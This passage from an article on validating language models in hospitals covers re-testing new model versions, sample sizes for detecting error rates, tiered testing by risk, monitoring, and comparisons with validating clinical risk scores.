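Version numbers are also a poor guide to performance on a particular task. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on Epoch AI's work tasks. In November, the next Claude version averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65%. Both newer models scored higher than their predecessors on Humanity's First Exam.

The hospital should keep its graded cases and run the new version on them, so that differences between patients don't affect the comparison. It should also add recent cases, since the notes may have changed. A short re-test finds only large changes. Suppose the old version made serious errors in 1% of summaries and the new one makes them in 3%. There is still about a one in five chance that a re-test of 100 cases would find at most one serious error in the new version, and the hospital might approve it.

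A checked grader makes larger re-tests practical, but a new version of the model may make kinds of errors that the grader was not checked on. Clinicians should read a fresh sample of summaries after every model change, including some that the grader passed.

### When there are too many uses to test

No hospital can locally validate a general-purpose model for everything staff might ask. MedHELM, a benchmark that McKinney and colleagues describe, divides clinical work into 121 tasks. Grading 300 cases for each task would mean 36,300 cases, which would take one clinician about five years of full-time work at 15 minutes a case. The vendor would have replaced the model long before then.

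One reply is to match the test to the harm that an unnoticed error could do.

| Use | Who would notice an error | Local test before use |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a notice about clinic hours | The person who asked | Ordinary checking |
| Drafting a discharge summary for a doctor to sign | The doctor, if they compare it with the notes | About 300 graded cases, repeat runs and a silent trial |
| Answering patients' medical questions with no clinician involved | Possibly nobody | Thousands of graded cases, then a randomised trial |

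The middle row depends on doctors checking the summaries. Comparing a summary with the notes takes time the tool was supposed to save, and doctors may check less as they come to trust it. If the model makes serious errors in 1% of summaries and doctors catch half of them, a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year still sends 50 summaries with serious errors to family doctors. The test should therefore include doctors working with the tool at normal speed, as well as graders with unlimited time.

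A hospital can also limit what the tool does. A button in the record system that sends fixed notes with a fixed prompt has one use, which the hospital can test, while an open chat window can be used in too many ways to test them all. But staff who find the approved tool too narrow may turn to a public chatbot, where the hospital cannot see what they ask or how good the answers are.

Monitoring can catch some of the remaining problems. Staff could read 50 randomly chosen summaries a month, which gives a 92% chance of finding at least one serious error if the rate has risen to 5%. A smaller rise, say from 1% to 2%, would take many months to detect. For an open chat tool, reading a sample of the requests is as useful as grading the answers, because it shows what staff use the tool for. If many of them have begun to ask about drug doses, that use needs its own test.

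These measures reduce the number of tests but give little information about untested uses. It is risky to test a model on one use and assume it will behave the same on similar ones. In Humanity's First Exam, the four questions in a group tested the same skill, but a model's failure on one only weakly predicted failure on the other three. A good result on discharge summaries is therefore some reassurance about clinic letters, but clinic letters still need their own test.

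### Where the comparison with risk scores breaks down

In one respect, a language model is easier to test than a risk model. A clinician can compare a summary with the notes on the same day, but one patient's outcome cannot show that a predicted risk of 20% was wrong, so a hospital has to wait until enough patients develop the outcome. The small hospital with 3,000 admissions a year needs ten months to collect 75 cases of sepsis, but it discharges 300 patients in about five weeks. This advantage applies only to tasks whose answer is in the record. A hospital that asks a language model to estimate the chance of readmission is using it as a risk score and needs to validate it as one, which includes collecting outcomes and checking calibration.

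Faults in a general-purpose model are harder to correct than faults in a risk score. Staff can correct a risk score that doubles everyone's odds by adjusting one number, and they can predict how the change will affect each patient. If a model's summaries omit allergies, staff can add an instruction to the prompt, but the new wording may change other parts of the summaries, so they have to repeat the test.

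Evidence from other hospitals also transfers differently. Hospitals running version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model all use the same formula, but hospitals that buy the same language model may use different prompts, documents and settings, in which case their results describe different systems. Hospitals can avoid this by agreeing on a version and a prompt. If ten of them each graded 300 summaries and found no serious errors, the combined 3,000 would be enough to rule out an average serious error rate above about 0.1%. Each hospital could still use its own 300 cases to check whether its notes caused errors that the others did not have.
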